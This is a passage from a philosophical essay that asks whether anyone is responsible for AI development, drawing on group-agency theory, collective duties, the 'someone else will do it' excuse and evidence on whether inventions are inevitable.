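An asteroid on course for the Earth would arrive whether or not anyone wanted it to, unless somebody could deflect it. A superintelligent machine, by contrast, would exist only because of what people did. If one exists in 2040, then it was always true that it would, but it was also always true that engineers would design it, companies would pay for the chips and governments would let them.

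Chrysippus's answer doesn't address the no-difference claim, which needs a different reply. The sick man needs a doctor, but if the town has ten, he doesn't need any particular one. Similarly, AI can't be built without developers, but it could perhaps be built without any particular one.

The philosopher Carneades, who led the rival Academy, thought Chrysippus underestimated what fate would rule out. He argued that if earlier causes fix every event, they also fix whether the man calls the doctor, and nothing is in our power. Since some things are in our power, he concluded, not everything happens by fate. Chrysippus had compared a person to a cylinder on a slope. Someone has to push the cylinder, but it rolls because of its own shape, and people likewise respond to events according to their own character. Cicero reports both views and thinks Chrysippus ends up committed to necessity in spite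 of himself.

Philosophers still debate this, but the argument gives people who build technology no special excuse. If the causal chain excuses the director of an AI company, it equally excuses a burglar and the judge who sends the burglar to prison. Chrysippus counted our decisions among the causes of events, so he did not share the view behind Brassier's paradox, that thinking has no power over events.

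### What "ought implies can" rules out

A more serious argument for the no-addressee claim comes from the principle that "ought implies can", which philosophers usually credit to Immanuel Kant. On this principle, a person has a duty to do something only if she can do it. A single engineer can't halt AI development around the world, so she has no duty to halt it. If the same is true of everyone else, it may seem that nobody has any duty in the matter.

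But the principle removes only the duties that people can't fulfil. The engineer can still refuse a particular task, report a failed safety test, or help colleagues organise. She may be wrong to do any of these things, but she can't excuse herself by saying that none would halt AI development, because nobody asked her to halt it alone.

What people can do also changes over time. A lifeguard who is drunk by noon can't rescue a swimmer at one o'clock, but he could have stayed sober. A town without a fire engine can't put out tonight's fire, but it can buy an engine before the next one. We can therefore accept "ought implies can" and still blame people for losing an ability or ask them to acquire one. Like the town, the legislators in the bank run could acquire an ability they lacked.

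The principle also doesn't stop anyone from calling an outcome bad. We can regret an earthquake without thinking that somebody should have prevented it. The no-addressee claim is about demands, which have to be made to someone who can understand and act on them. Slowing AI down would probably require more than individual engineers can do, so whether anyone can be told to do it depends largely on whether companies and states can receive demands too.

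### How a board can have a view of its own

A group agent is an organisation that forms its own judgements and acts on them by a decision procedure. In *Group Responsibility*, List (2019) begins by saying that any agent, human or not, must represent how things are, have a goal, and be able to act on its surroundings to pursue that goal in light of what it represents. Even a thermostat meets these conditions, since it registers the temperature, has a target and switches the heating on.

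List sets three further conditions for holding an agent responsible, which rule out blaming things like thermostats. The agent must be able to judge whether its choices are right or wrong and to act on that judgement. It must have reasonable access to the information it needs to judge them. And it must control its choices, which for List means at least that it had alternatives and that its own attitudes made the difference to which one it chose. A company can meet all three conditions. For example, it might have a committee that considers whether a product is safe enough to sell, engineers who report to the committee, and managers who cancel the product if the committee rejects it.

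List and the philosopher Philip Pettit have a good argument that "the company thinks" is not just shorthand for what most of its members think. Suppose an AI company's three board members agree to release a model only if it is both adequately tested and needed by customers. They vote as follows.

| | Tested? | Needed? | Release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Brown | Yes | No | No |
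| Chen | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The board's majority positions contradict each other, even though each member's views are consistent. The board has agreed to release any model that is both tested and needed. By two votes to one, it holds that this model is tested, that it is needed, and that the company should not release it.

List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no voting rule always produces a complete and consistent set of judgements if it accepts any consistent views that members may hold, gives every member equal weight, and treats every question in the same way. A board has to give up at least one of these requirements, and the last is the obvious candidate. It can vote only on testing and need and let those answers settle the release, or it can vote only on the release and not ask for a majority view of the reasons. Pettit observes in *Deliberative Democracy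 and the Discursive Dilemma* that the ideal of deciding by public discussion doesn't tell a group which of these to choose.

With these votes, the first method releases the model and the second doesn't. So what the board thinks depends on its procedure as well as its members' opinions. The first method can even produce a decision that every member opposes. List describes a three-judge court that may find a defendant liable only if he did the act, the contract prohibited it, and the contract was valid. Each judge rejects a different one of these conditions and accepts the other two, so all three think the defendant isn't liable. But each condition gets two yes votes, so a court that votes on the conditions separately finds him liable.

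Members can manipulate such procedures. Suppose the board votes on whether a model has been adequately tested and whether it is needed. If Brown foresees that sincere votes would lead to the model's release, she can block it by voting that the tests are inadequate, even though she believes the opposite. Critics conclude that a group's supposed view is only the result of its members' tactics. This is a good reason not to assume that board minutes record what members believe, but it doesn't show that the group has no view. The board has officially found the tests inadequate, so if it is selling the model next month, a regulator can ask Brown and her colleagues why.

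List also argues that group agents are real because social scientists can't do without them. Economists explain what firms do by treating them as agents that pursue profit, and theorists of the Cold War treated the United States and the Soviet Union as rational players. But treating a firm as an agent may be no more than a useful model, like treating traffic as a fluid, and List claims only that this argument gives us a provisional reason to believe that group agents are real. The example of the board is more persuasive because it shows how a group's judgement can differ from its members' judgements.

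### The objection that only people are responsible

Many philosophers still deny that groups are responsible for anything. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility*, they make two main claims, which go back to Max Weber and H. D. Lewis. The first is that groups can't form intentions and so don't really act. The second is that groups aren't morally blameworthy in the way that responsibility requires. On this view, when a company dumps poison in a river, the people to blame are the person who opened the valve and the person who ordered it.

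People usually reply with a case that Pettit made familiar. In 1987 the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a car ferry, sank on its way from Zeebrugge to Dover, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found that the company was sloppy at every level, but no individual's legal responsibility turned out to match the scale of the disaster. If only individuals can be responsible, much of the blame for those deaths belongs to nobody.

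List warns against concluding too quickly that the company must therefore be to blame, because sometimes nobody is. If pedestrians happen to converge on a town square and a stampede follows, people may get hurt although no one did anything wrong. The ferry company is a better target for blame because, unlike the pedestrians as a group, it had a way of making decisions and could have made them differently.

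Individualists can also point out that a fine on a company falls on shareholders and employees who may have done nothing wrong. List suggests restricting what the company is allowed to do, as well as fining it. He adds that the law could require powerful organisations to show, before they start operating, that they have procedures that make them fit to be held responsible. A ferry company that couldn't show this would not get a licence to carry passengers.

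We can reject the no-addressee claim about companies without settling this dispute, because both sides accept that someone can be addressed. List thinks we can address the company, and the individualists think we can address its directors, managers and owners. They disagree about who should be blamed and punished when something goes wrong.

Like a company, a state qualifies, since it has ministries that gather information, a legislature or ruler that decides, and officials who carry out the decisions. The AI industry doesn't currently qualify, because it has no vote that binds its members, and companies competing for the same customers have no shared view about when to release a model. "Humanity" is even less organised, and capitalism, which Land describes as if it wanted to escape, has no institution that could consider an objection. So the no-addressee claim is true of technology as a whole,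 but not of many of the organisations that develop it.

### Can humanity have a duty?

People still say humanity ought to slow AI down, just as they say it ought to stop heating the planet. The philosopher Stephanie Collins argues in *Abilities and Obligations* that such claims are half right, because a group that isn't an agent can have abilities, but can't have obligations if it is very large.

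In one of Collins's examples, the participants in a market can bring milk prices into line with one another, although none of them can do this alone and nobody coordinates it. She gives three reasons for calling this an ability of the group. The result depends on how people's actions fit together, as when one person sells and another buys. Different people could have produced the same result. And the group's ability explains the result better than a long list of individual purchases does. She doesn't extend this to volcanoes, because nobody's intentions produce an eruption.

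Obligations differ from abilities because they are meant to guide decisions. Humanity can't make a decision, so telling it what it ought to do guides nobody. Collins concludes that humanity is probably able to alleviate global warming but has no obligation to do so. She reports that Holly Lawford-Smith denies that groups like humanity have either abilities or obligations, while Bill Wringe, Anne Schwenkenbecher and several others think they can have both.

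Her view separates two claims that people who call technology agentless tend to treat as one. Suppose all governments and companies could together slow AI down by acting in a certain way, but they have no common institution. If they could realistically manage this, the no-joint-control claim is false, but there is still no single body to which we could address the demand.

Virginia Held considered a smaller version of this problem in 1970, in an article about whether a random collection of people can be responsible. She imagined strangers on an underground train who watch one passenger attack another when together they could easily stop him. What they should do is obvious, so she thought we could blame them for not doing it. She also imagined three passers-by who find a man trapped under a collapsed building and can't agree how to free him. She thought it would be unfair to blame them for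 not carrying out one particular plan, but that we could blame them for not agreeing on any way to choose one.

Held also thought that blame works differently in the two kinds of group. In a passage that List quotes, she says that if a random collection is responsible, each of its members seems to be responsible too. This doesn't follow for an organised group, because a proper description of the group includes its method of making decisions.

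AI developers resemble the passers-by at the collapsed building more than the passengers on the train, since they disagree about what should be done. For such cases, Collins proposed in *Collectives' Duties and Collectivisation Duties* (2013) that individuals have duties to take steps towards forming a group that can act, and that the group, once formed, has the duty to act. In *Group Duties* (2019), she calls collections of agents with no shared goals or decision procedure "combinations" and denies that they can have duties. According to the review of *Group Duties* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, when no other group is better placed to help, each member still has a duty to be responsive to the others, with the aim of producing the outcome or forming a group that can.

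Her critics think this gives up too much. In *Joint Duties and Global Moral Obligations*, Schwenkenbecher argues that people in an unorganised group can together hold duties that belong neither to a group agent nor to each person separately. If two strangers must lift a fallen beam to save someone, neither has a duty to lift it alone, because neither could, but Schwenkenbecher thinks they have a joint duty to lift it. *Distributing Collective Obligation* argues that when one of them believes the other won't help, she is excused only if she is also ready to lift if he changes his mind.

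In practice, the first stranger should do nearly the same thing under either view. On Collins's account she should try to get the second stranger to cooperate. On her critics' account she should be prepared to lift with him, which would be of little use if he didn't know it. The views differ mainly on what went wrong if the beam stays where it is, and on whether this was one failure by two people or two separate failures.

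The duty to stand ready is too weak by itself. Suppose ten AI companies would each pause if the other nine did, but none of them says so. Each reasonably doubts the others, so none pauses. This could continue for years, with all ten fulfilling their duty to stand ready. A duty to take steps towards organising fits this case better, because it requires at least one of them to make an offer.

### Many hands

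Organised bodies have the opposite difficulty. So many people contribute to a decision that it can be hard to say who is responsible for it. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this the problem of many hands in a 1980 article on public officials. He wanted to judge officials individually by what they contributed and what they knew. He rejected holding only the person at the top responsible, because that person often knows little about what happened. He also rejected blaming the organisation as a whole, because this tends to excuse everyone in it.

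Suppose an AI model helps a criminal make a poison. One team chose the training data, another tested the model and reported doubts, a manager shortened the testing period, and the board approved the release after reading a two-page summary. Each can truthfully say the others could have prevented it. List suggests looking at the roles people knowingly and voluntarily play. Some carry out the organisation's decisions, others, such as directors, shareholders and even regulators, authorise them, and a third group, including founders and policy makers, design the organisation itself. The manager who shortened the testing carried out a decision, but whoever wrote the rule that let one manager do this may have contributed just as much.

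Measuring each person's responsibility by the difference she made fails in an ordinary vote. If a safety committee of five needs three votes to approve a release and all five vote for it, the 
release would have been approved without any one member's vote, so by this measure no member is responsible for approving it.

List mentions a better test, which philosophers call NESS. Under this test, someone contributes to a result if their action was a necessary element of a set of actions that was sufficient for it. Any committee member's vote, together with two of the others, is enough to approve the release, but those two wouldn't be enough without it, so each of the five votes counts as a contribution. The members therefore can't excuse themselves by pointing to one another, and it seems that a company can't excuse itself by pointing to its rivals either.

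### "If I don't, someone else will"

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies today's AI systems, told *The New York Times* in 2023 that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done the work if he hadn't. Hinton applied this replaceability argument to his past work, but people also use it when deciding what to do next. Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk in May 2015, before they founded OpenAI, that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen, it would be good for someone other than Google to get there first.

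People draw two different conclusions from the idea that no one controls the process. Barnett and colleagues at Mechanize want to speed up the automation of work, and hold that our only real choice is whether to hasten it ourselves or wait for others to begin it. Anthropic argues that careful developers must take part. In the constitution it published in 2026 to guide its Claude models, it calls its position a calculated bet that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave the frontier to others.

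The philosopher Jonathan Glover discussed such reasoning in "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975). His example was a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that nobody should do this work, but says that if he turned the job down, someone else would take it. Glover distinguished this from the excuse that one's contribution is too small to matter. To show what is wrong with the second excuse, he imagined a hundred bandits who raid a village where a hundred people each have a bowl of a hundred beans. If each bandit takes one bowl, he robs someone. If each instead takes one bean from every bowl, no villager notices what any single bandit took, but the villagers go just as hungry. Since small harms add up, we can't count each of them as nothing.

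The scientist's excuse is harder to dismiss, because his replacement might do all of the same harm. Derek Parfit discusses such cases in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Suppose two gunmen shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Each gunman can say that the man would have died anyway. Parfit answers that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone, even if it makes no difference by itself. The people who together do the harm are the smallest group for whom the harm would not have happened if they had all acted differently, which in this case means both gunmen.

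The argument also applies to two AI companies if each builds a dangerous system and could say that the other would build it anyway. But Parfit's answer doesn't settle what a company should do if its rival really won't stop. To settle that, we have to look more closely at what "someone else will do it" means.

Suppose a new AI system is good at breaking into computer networks, and hospitals need two years to secure theirs. If a careful company releases the system now, there is a 1% chance each month of a disastrous attack until the hospitals are ready. If the company holds back, a rival is certain to release an equally capable system in nine months. A rival with weaker safeguards would double the monthly risk to 2%, and where both systems are on sale, attackers use the less safe one. The chance of at least one attack during the two years is as follows.

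| What happens | Months of risk | Chance of an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Careful company releases now, and this keeps the rival out | 24 at 1% | 21% |
| Company holds back, and the rival is equally careful | 15 at 1% | 14% |
| Company holds back, and the rival is less careful | 15 at 2% | 26% |
| Company releases now, and the less careful rival follows anyway | 9 at 1%, then 15 at 2% | 33% |

The chance of a disaster varies from 14% to 33% across the rows, even though somebody releases the system in every row and "someone else will do it" is therefore always true. If the rival is equally careful, holding back alone lets the company reduce the risk by a third, because the nine-month delay gives the hospitals time. The company can claim to make no difference only if the rival would release the system just as soon, in much the same form, and with equally good safeguards.

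People who want to speed up automation can hardly claim that their work makes no difference. If Mechanize's work doesn't bring automation closer, the company's founders have lost their reason for doing it. If it does, they are responsible for the earlier arrival and whatever good or harm comes of it. Barnett and colleagues can accept this, since they believe that automation will make people much richer and that sooner is better. But their case then depends on whether that is true, and the argument that someone else would do the work anyway adds very little to it.

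The argument for careful developers is stronger. If the careful company keeps a less careful rival out of the market, going ahead reduces the risk from 26% to 21% (first and third rows of the table). If the rival's system carried a monthly risk of about 1.6%, going ahead would leave the total risk unchanged. In the fourth row, the rival enters anyway, and the careful company has only added nine months of danger. The company may then say that it influences the rival, for instance by developing safety methods that the rival copies. If these cut the rival's monthly risk to 1%, the total falls back to 21%, and taking part was the better choice. But the careful company's success may also attract investors to the rival. If the rival then releases its less safe system after three months instead of nine, the total rises to 37%.

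A careful developer needs evidence about how quickly others would catch up, how much worse they would be, and how its own work affects them. But it is a poor judge of all three, because it benefits from concluding that it can continue.

A company that builds dangerous systems only because its rivals will would lose that reason if the rivals agreed to stop. We can therefore ask it to say publicly what agreement it would accept, how it would check that others were complying, and what it is doing to bring about such an agreement. A company that would keep building even if its rivals agreed to stop has some other reason, and should state it.

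## Would the same technologies arrive whoever built them?

A company that says a rival would build the same system anyway is relying on the claim that a technology arrives once its prerequisites exist, whoever is working on it. Barnett and colleagues defend this claim at length in an October 2025 essay. They have a commercial interest in people believing it, because their company, Mechanize, is trying to automate the whole economy, and the essay ends by inviting software engineers to help "accelerate the inevitable". But sociologists with no such interest reached similar conclusions a century ago.

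### The case that the future is already written

The essay begins from the idea that "the tech tree is discovered, not forged". A tech tree is a diagram that shows which inventions a society needs before it can make others. For example, nobody could build a telescope until someone had learned to grind lenses. Barnett and colleagues think the tree leaves people very little choice, and they offer two kinds of evidence.

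One kind of evidence that the same technologies would arrive whoever built them is simultaneous invention. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the method of making aluminium that the industry still uses. Frank Whittle and Hans von Ohain ran their first jet engines within about a month of each other in 1937. The other kind is that societies with no contact invent the same things. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, he found irrigated fields, rectangular street grids, tax officials and a professional army, in a civilisation that had developed apart from his own for more than ten thousand years.

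They also argue that people do not control where technology goes. They acknowledge that the world has stopped human cloning and that the United States nearly gave up nuclear power, but they say that coal and gas can replace nuclear power and that cloning would take decades to give anyone an advantage. They expect attempts to prevent a technology to fail when it has no substitute and gives a large, quick advantage, as nuclear weapons do. As evidence, they cite the failure of restrictions on printing, machinery exports and encryption.

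They then apply this to AI with an example about cleaning rooms. A person with a vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, so cleaning a thousand rooms takes a lot of people, while a thousand robots could do it with none. They argue that machines that replace workers will outcompete tools that assist them, so someone will build the replacements, and "the only real choice" is whether to hasten this or wait for others to start. They also argue that full automation is desirable, because it would bring great wealth and medical cures that could extend billions of lives.

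This last argument is hard to reconcile with the claim about the only real choice. Barnett and colleagues use it to dissuade readers from delaying automation, which they concede may be possible. They think delay would be a bad choice, but that judgement depends on its harms and benefits, not on the shape of the tech tree. The tree also doesn't determine who owns the robots or who receives the money they earn.

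Drago's *Technocalvinism* answers the essay point by point. Drago is a co-founder of Workshop Labs, which is developing AI models that serve individual users, so he has a commercial interest in the opposite conclusion. He notes that the essay first claims that technologies in general appear soon after they become possible, but later claims only that those giving a decisive advantage are sure to arrive. He objects that this makes the theory impossible to refute, because if a society could have built something and didn't, the theory's defenders can always say that the advantage can't have been decisive.

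That is a fair complaint about how the essay treats cloning, but the theory would be testable if its defenders said in advance which technologies give a decisive advantage and how long people can resist them. The essay does neither for full automation, which it says will come in "the long-run".

### Counting inventors

The first kind of evidence comes from older and better research than the essay's few examples suggest. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, Ogburn and Thomas (1922) listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people made independently at about the same time. According to *Progression of the Inevitable*, they collected their cases from scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks. They concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place, and that it doesn't depend on any single inventor.

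The sociologist Robert Merton, who had found 261 cases of multiple discovery by 1961, held that all scientific discoveries are in principle multiple, and that those made only once need a special explanation. *Classics in Historiography of Science* gives his example of Henry Cavendish. Many of Cavendish's findings remained unknown after his death, so other scientists made them again. Barnett and colleagues quote Merton on this point.

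They don't quote what he wrote two years later. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, says that discoveries are inevitable only under conditions that nobody has properly identified. Historians usually know who solved a problem, but not how many others worked on it and failed, so we don't know how many competent people must work on a problem to make a solution likely within a given time. Merton was worried about funding agencies that wanted to avoid paying for the same research twice. He warned that if they supported only one group on each problem, a discovery "may become anything but inevitable", at least for a while.

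He also thought that other scientists would eventually have made a great scientist's discoveries, but that it would have taken a considerable number of them. Losing one exceptional person therefore delays a field's progress, and losing most of the people in the field may delay it much longer.

In *How common is independent discovery?*, Clancy points out another weakness of lists of multiples. They show that several people can have the same idea, but not how often this happens. A list of 148 people who had each won a lottery twice would tell us very little about the odds of winning. To find a rate, someone has to start with inventions chosen for some reason other than being multiples, and then look for rival inventors.

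*How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (Potter, 2025) examines about 190 major inventions made between 1800 and 1970, taken from a Wikipedia timeline. For 105 of them, Potter found more than one person who had seriously tried to make the invention or had described a workable version. For 72, or 38% of all the inventions, more than one person had succeeded or come close. Seven men in four countries independently discovered stainless steel, and inventors in England and Scotland made more than thirty attempts at a mechanical reaper before Cyrus McCormick first ran his in 1831. The rate of multiple invention barely changed over the period or between kinds of invention.

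Potter tried to exclude copies. For example, Thomas Hancock worked out how to vulcanise rubber after Charles Goodyear did, but apparently only because he had studied a sample of Goodyear's rubber. Their two patents look like a multiple invention, but Hancock might never have started without Goodyear.

The law professor Mark Lemley reached a stronger conclusion in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* (2012). Drawing on earlier surveys of hundreds of important technologies, he argued that two or more teams had independently produced nearly all of them at about the same time. He was criticizing patent law, which gives the whole reward to one inventor on the theory that the public would otherwise have gone without the invention.

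Studies of ordinary inventions give much lower figures. Potter reports that Clancy, after comparing several estimates, tentatively put simultaneous discovery in science at 2% to 3%, and the chance that someone will reinvent a given invention within the next decade at about 8%. If that 8% stayed constant, it would take about 83 years for an invention to have an even chance of being reinvented. A study of legal disputes over who had invented something first implied a rate of only 0.02% a year.

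Part of the gap arises because Potter chose some of the most important inventions in history, and important problems attract more people. The low figures probably also understate how replaceable inventors are, because once a telephone is on sale, nobody has much reason to invent one. We want to know how soon someone else would have invented the telephone if Bell and his patent had never existed, and no count of actual inventions measures that directly.

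Some inventions also arrive long after their prerequisites, contrary to what Barnett and colleagues say. Potter, quoted on the blog (Roughly) Daily, gives the example of the maser, the microwave forerunner of the laser. Its scientific and technical ingredients had existed for decades before the physicist Charles Townes thought of combining them. Potter suspects that such waits are common.

### A thousand people in an orchard

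In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), the historian of science Derek de Solla Price showed why frequent multiple independent discoveries don't prove that discoveries are inevitable. He imagined a thousand discoveries as apples on a tree, with a thousand seekers each reaching for one at random without seeing what the others are doing.

The chance that a particular seeker misses a particular apple is 999 in 1,000. The chance that all thousand seekers miss it is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 0.368. So about 368 discoveries go unmade, about 368 have exactly one discoverer, and about 264 have two or more. A historian who studied only the discoveries people made would see 632 of them and find that 42% were multiples. He might well conclude that discoveries are bound to happen, even though more than a third of the possible discoveries were never made.

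Potter's figure for successes and near-successes is 38%, a little lower than this. His data are therefore compatible with people having missed many important inventions within their reach.

Chance also fits the research that people often cite for the opposite view. The psychologist Dean Simonton added other lists to Ogburn and Thomas's and obtained 1,546 cases. He found that twofold discoveries are much more common than threefold ones, which are more common than fourfold ones, roughly as a chance process would predict. Kelly (2010), in *Convergence*, takes Simonton's results as a sign that inventors are interchangeable, as they would be if each invention had to happen. But in Price's orchard, the seekers are completely interchangeable and no particular discovery is certain, yet the same pattern appears, with about 184 discoveries made twice, 61 made three times and 15 made four times.

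The results depend heavily on how many people are looking, as Merton said they would.

| Seekers for 1,000 possible discoveries | Missed | Made once | Made more than once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 61% | 30% | 9% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 37% | 26% |
| 2,000 | 14% | 27% | 59% |
| 3,000 | 5% | 15% | 80% |

Researchers crowd towards problems that look valuable and solvable rather than choosing at random, so far more people than average seek a discovery that would make its owner rich. Powerful AI is about as conspicuous as any prize has ever been, and so many people now work on it that the bottom row is probably a better guide than the top one. But the number of researchers depends on people's decisions, and it rises when investors put money into a field and falls when they take it out.

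A determinist can also reply that chance affects when a discovery happens but, over enough time, hardly affects whether it happens, because an apple left on the tree is still there next year. If the thousand seekers return for a second round and again pick at random, the share of apples that nobody has ever found falls to 14%, and after a third round to 5%.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this idea the technological completion conjecture. It holds that unless efforts at scientific and technological development effectively stop, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. In his view, our short-term choices can affect when we get particular capabilities but not which ones we eventually have.

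The conjecture applies only if research efforts continue, which excludes many possible futures. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that American missiles were approaching, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. If he and his superiors had believed the report, a nuclear war might have ended most research for a very long time. The order in which dangerous and protective technologies arrive could therefore determine whether research continues.

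The conjecture could also be false even if research continues, because people might never build some possible technology. Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) reports that people delayed, abandoned or never built a surprising number of promising technologies that many at the time had thought inevitable. None of these cases can refute Bostrom's conjecture, since somebody may still build the technology in a thousand years. But a conjecture that allows for a delay of two centuries is nearly useless to anyone deciding what to do about AI this decade.

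### Wheels without carts

The evidence from isolated civilisations has a selection problem. Barnett and colleagues compare two empires with cities, kings and armies, and the similarities they find are features that empires generally have. Maas describes the general mistake in *No True Scotland*. If we count only societies with monuments, roads and officials as civilisations, it is circular to conclude that all civilisations converged on these features.

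Maas, who studies AI governance, has collected cases of societies that developed in different ways. Cahokia, near modern St Louis, became a complex and powerful hierarchical society without writing. Navigators in the Marshall Islands made charts out of sticks and memorised them before a voyage. People in the Amazon basin built in wood and earth and cultivated an area of forest at least the size of France, which outsiders mistook for wilderness for centuries. Maas suggests that we underestimate such societies partly because wood rots and burns, so the surviving evidence overrepresents people who built in stone.

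The best case is the wheel, which Barnett and colleagues list among the things that separate civilisations invented. Drago points out that the people of Mesoamerica put wheels on toys but didn't use them for transport. Historians often explain this by the lack of animals that could pull a cart. Drago is not convinced, because people can push a wheelbarrow, and the Incas had llamas but loaded goods on the llamas' backs. The Maya also had good roads, including paved, raised causeways three metres or more across, one of which ran for over sixty miles.

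He may be too quick to dismiss the usual explanation, since a llama pulls much less than an ox and a wheelbarrow is little help on a mountain path. Even so, the wheel appeared in Mexico, as a determinist would expect, but people there used it very differently from people in Spain. Movable type had a similar history. Printers in China had it about four centuries before Gutenberg, but a script with thousands of characters made a set of type expensive, and printing with it had much less effect there than it later did in Europe.

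Many people will feel that such cases are too remote to tell us about semiconductors. Maas agrees that recent history is the better guide, but he thinks nobody has found a principled reason to exclude the rest. Counting only the technologies that led to the industrial revolution would be hard, because historians disagree about whether it depended on coal, population, printing or a culture of improvement, and therefore about which technologies to count.

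A better reason for caution is that the modern world is connected. Cahokia could do without writing because no literate rival was in reach. Today, once an invention succeeds anywhere, everyone else can copy it, so a useful technology is much more likely to spread around the world. This also means we can't count the companies and countries that end up with it as independent evidence that it had to exist, as we could with the Aztecs and the Spanish.

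### When early chance decides

Barnett and colleagues compare technology with evolution, in which vertebrates and octopuses separately evolved camera-like eyes. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould, in a passage that Clancy quotes, argued instead that if we could replay the history of life with one small early change, it would take a radically different course. Evolution supplies examples for both sides, so the comparison can't settle much about technology.

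The economist W. Brian Arthur and his colleagues used a simple model to show how small early events can have lasting effects. An urn contains one red ball and one white ball. You draw a ball at random, put it back with another of the same colour, and repeat this many times. Each draw is like a customer choosing between two designs of machine, where the more popular design is more attractive because more mechanics can repair it and more shops stock its parts.

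If the first ball is red, the share of red balls rises from 50% to 67%, and the next draw is twice as likely to be red as white. After a hundred draws, any number of red draws from none to a hundred is equally likely. The share eventually settles, at almost any value. Once the urn holds 500 balls of each colour, another red ball raises the share only from 50% to 50.05%, so someone who wanted more red balls would have had far more effect by intervening at the start. If the feedback is stronger, so that the leading colour is drawn more often than its share of the balls, one colour eventually takes up nearly the whole urn, which economists call lock-in.

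The usual example is the QWERTY keyboard. The economic historian Paul David argued in 1985 that QWERTY became the standard, even though August Dvorak had designed a faster layout, because typists learned the layout offices had and offices bought the layout typists knew. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed this in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). They found that the best evidence for Dvorak's layout came from a wartime US Navy test in which Dvorak seems to have been involved. A government test in 1956 found that retraining typists wasn't worth the cost. If they are right, QWERTY shows only that a market can settle on one of several layouts that are about equally good.

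Like the story of the bicycle's air-filled tyre, this concerns only the form a technology took. MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability* (1998) gives a similar case, claiming that household refrigerators run on electric motors rather than gas because of electric power companies' influence over consumers. Households would have had refrigerators either way.

With AI, though, people may care most about the form. Drago hopes for systems that help people work, and he thinks they could benefit from an early lead. Governments subsidised solar panels through the years when they couldn't compete, and the panels became cheaper as manufacturers made more of them. He thinks tools that assist workers could improve in the same way while workers still have wages to spend on them. Acting early also fits Arthur's urn model, in which each added ball has the most effect while there are few in the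 urn.

But solar power also shows that an early lead may not last, since coal and oil had been dominant for generations when solar began to catch up. If Barnett and colleagues are right that machines that replace workers will eventually be much cheaper, customers will probably switch to them whatever they bought first. Drago accepts that he can't guarantee success. His argument is stronger when he says that Mechanize can't either, and that a company trying to make automation happen sooner is itself trying to change what gets built first.

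### What fast followers show about AI

AI companies follow one another closely. In September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, but kept the method largely secret. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 for anyone to download and reported that it did about as well as o1 on mathematics and programming. A lag of four months looks like good evidence that it makes no difference which company goes first.

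This is weaker evidence than it would be if the companies had worked in isolation, as Hall and Héroult did. Both built on the transformer, the neural network design that Google researchers published in 2017, and both used Nvidia's chips. Researchers also move between firms and sometimes leave to start new ones, as Anthropic's founders left OpenAI. And a follower knows that the approach works and is worth paying for, which the leader didn't know. DeepSeek's position was closer to that of Hancock, who had Goodyear's rubber in front of him, than to Héroult's.

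Suppose a new training method is so expensive and uncertain that each company has only a 5% chance of succeeding with it in any year. Once one company succeeds, the rest copy it within six months. The first success takes two and a half years on average with ten companies, and about ten years with two. The gap between leader and follower is six months in both cases, so that gap alone can't show whether the first success was nearly certain to come soon or could easily have taken another decade.

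Drago thinks that several first steps in AI were of the second sort. Publishing the transformer didn't maximise Google's profits. OpenAI began as a non-profit, with a billion dollars promised by donors who expected no return. Most people there did not expect ChatGPT to succeed. He concludes that these decisions brought general AI decades closer. He may be right, but he can't show it, because we don't know who else would have taken the same steps or when. Many groups were working on neural networks for language by 2017, so it would be a mistake to treat any one of them as indispensable.

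Barnett and colleagues estimate from Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022, about two years after it became possible. But the chips existed in such numbers because of earlier decisions, many of which had nothing to do with AI. Neural networks made slow progress for decades, then did much better once researchers ran them on processors that manufacturers had developed for video games. The computer scientist Sara Hooker uses the term "hardware lottery" for the way a research idea can win out because it suits the available machines. Maas notes that this didn't lock the field in permanently, since neural networks eventually succeeded. But their success might have come much later if fewer people had wanted realistic graphics.

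Catch-up times are still useful for estimating roughly how long rivals would need to match a new capability if the company that first demonstrated it withdrew the product. For o1 this was apparently a few months, so OpenAI could have gained little time by withdrawing it. Catch-up times are much less useful for predicting how long rivals would take to build a system that nobody has built yet, because they would have nothing to copy. They can't show what would happen if the leader and its followers all stopped, because every measured lag comes from a period when they were all trying to go faster.

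## How can competition take choices away from companies and states?

AI companies keep trying to go faster largely because each expects to lose something if another gets ahead. This kind of competition is the most convincing explanation of how technology could become agentless. As in a bank run, everyone can act in their own interest and still help cause a result that almost nobody wanted.

In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe, who later joined Google DeepMind, proposed a theory he called military–economic adaptationism. He argued that economic and military competition limits how societies and their technologies can develop. A kingdom may refuse firearms for religious reasons, and a workshop may refuse steam power out of loyalty to its craftsmen. But if armies with firearms win battles and steam makes cloth cheaper, neighbours will conquer the kingdom and the workshop's customers will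 buy elsewhere, so the societies and firms that remain will be those that adopted what worked.

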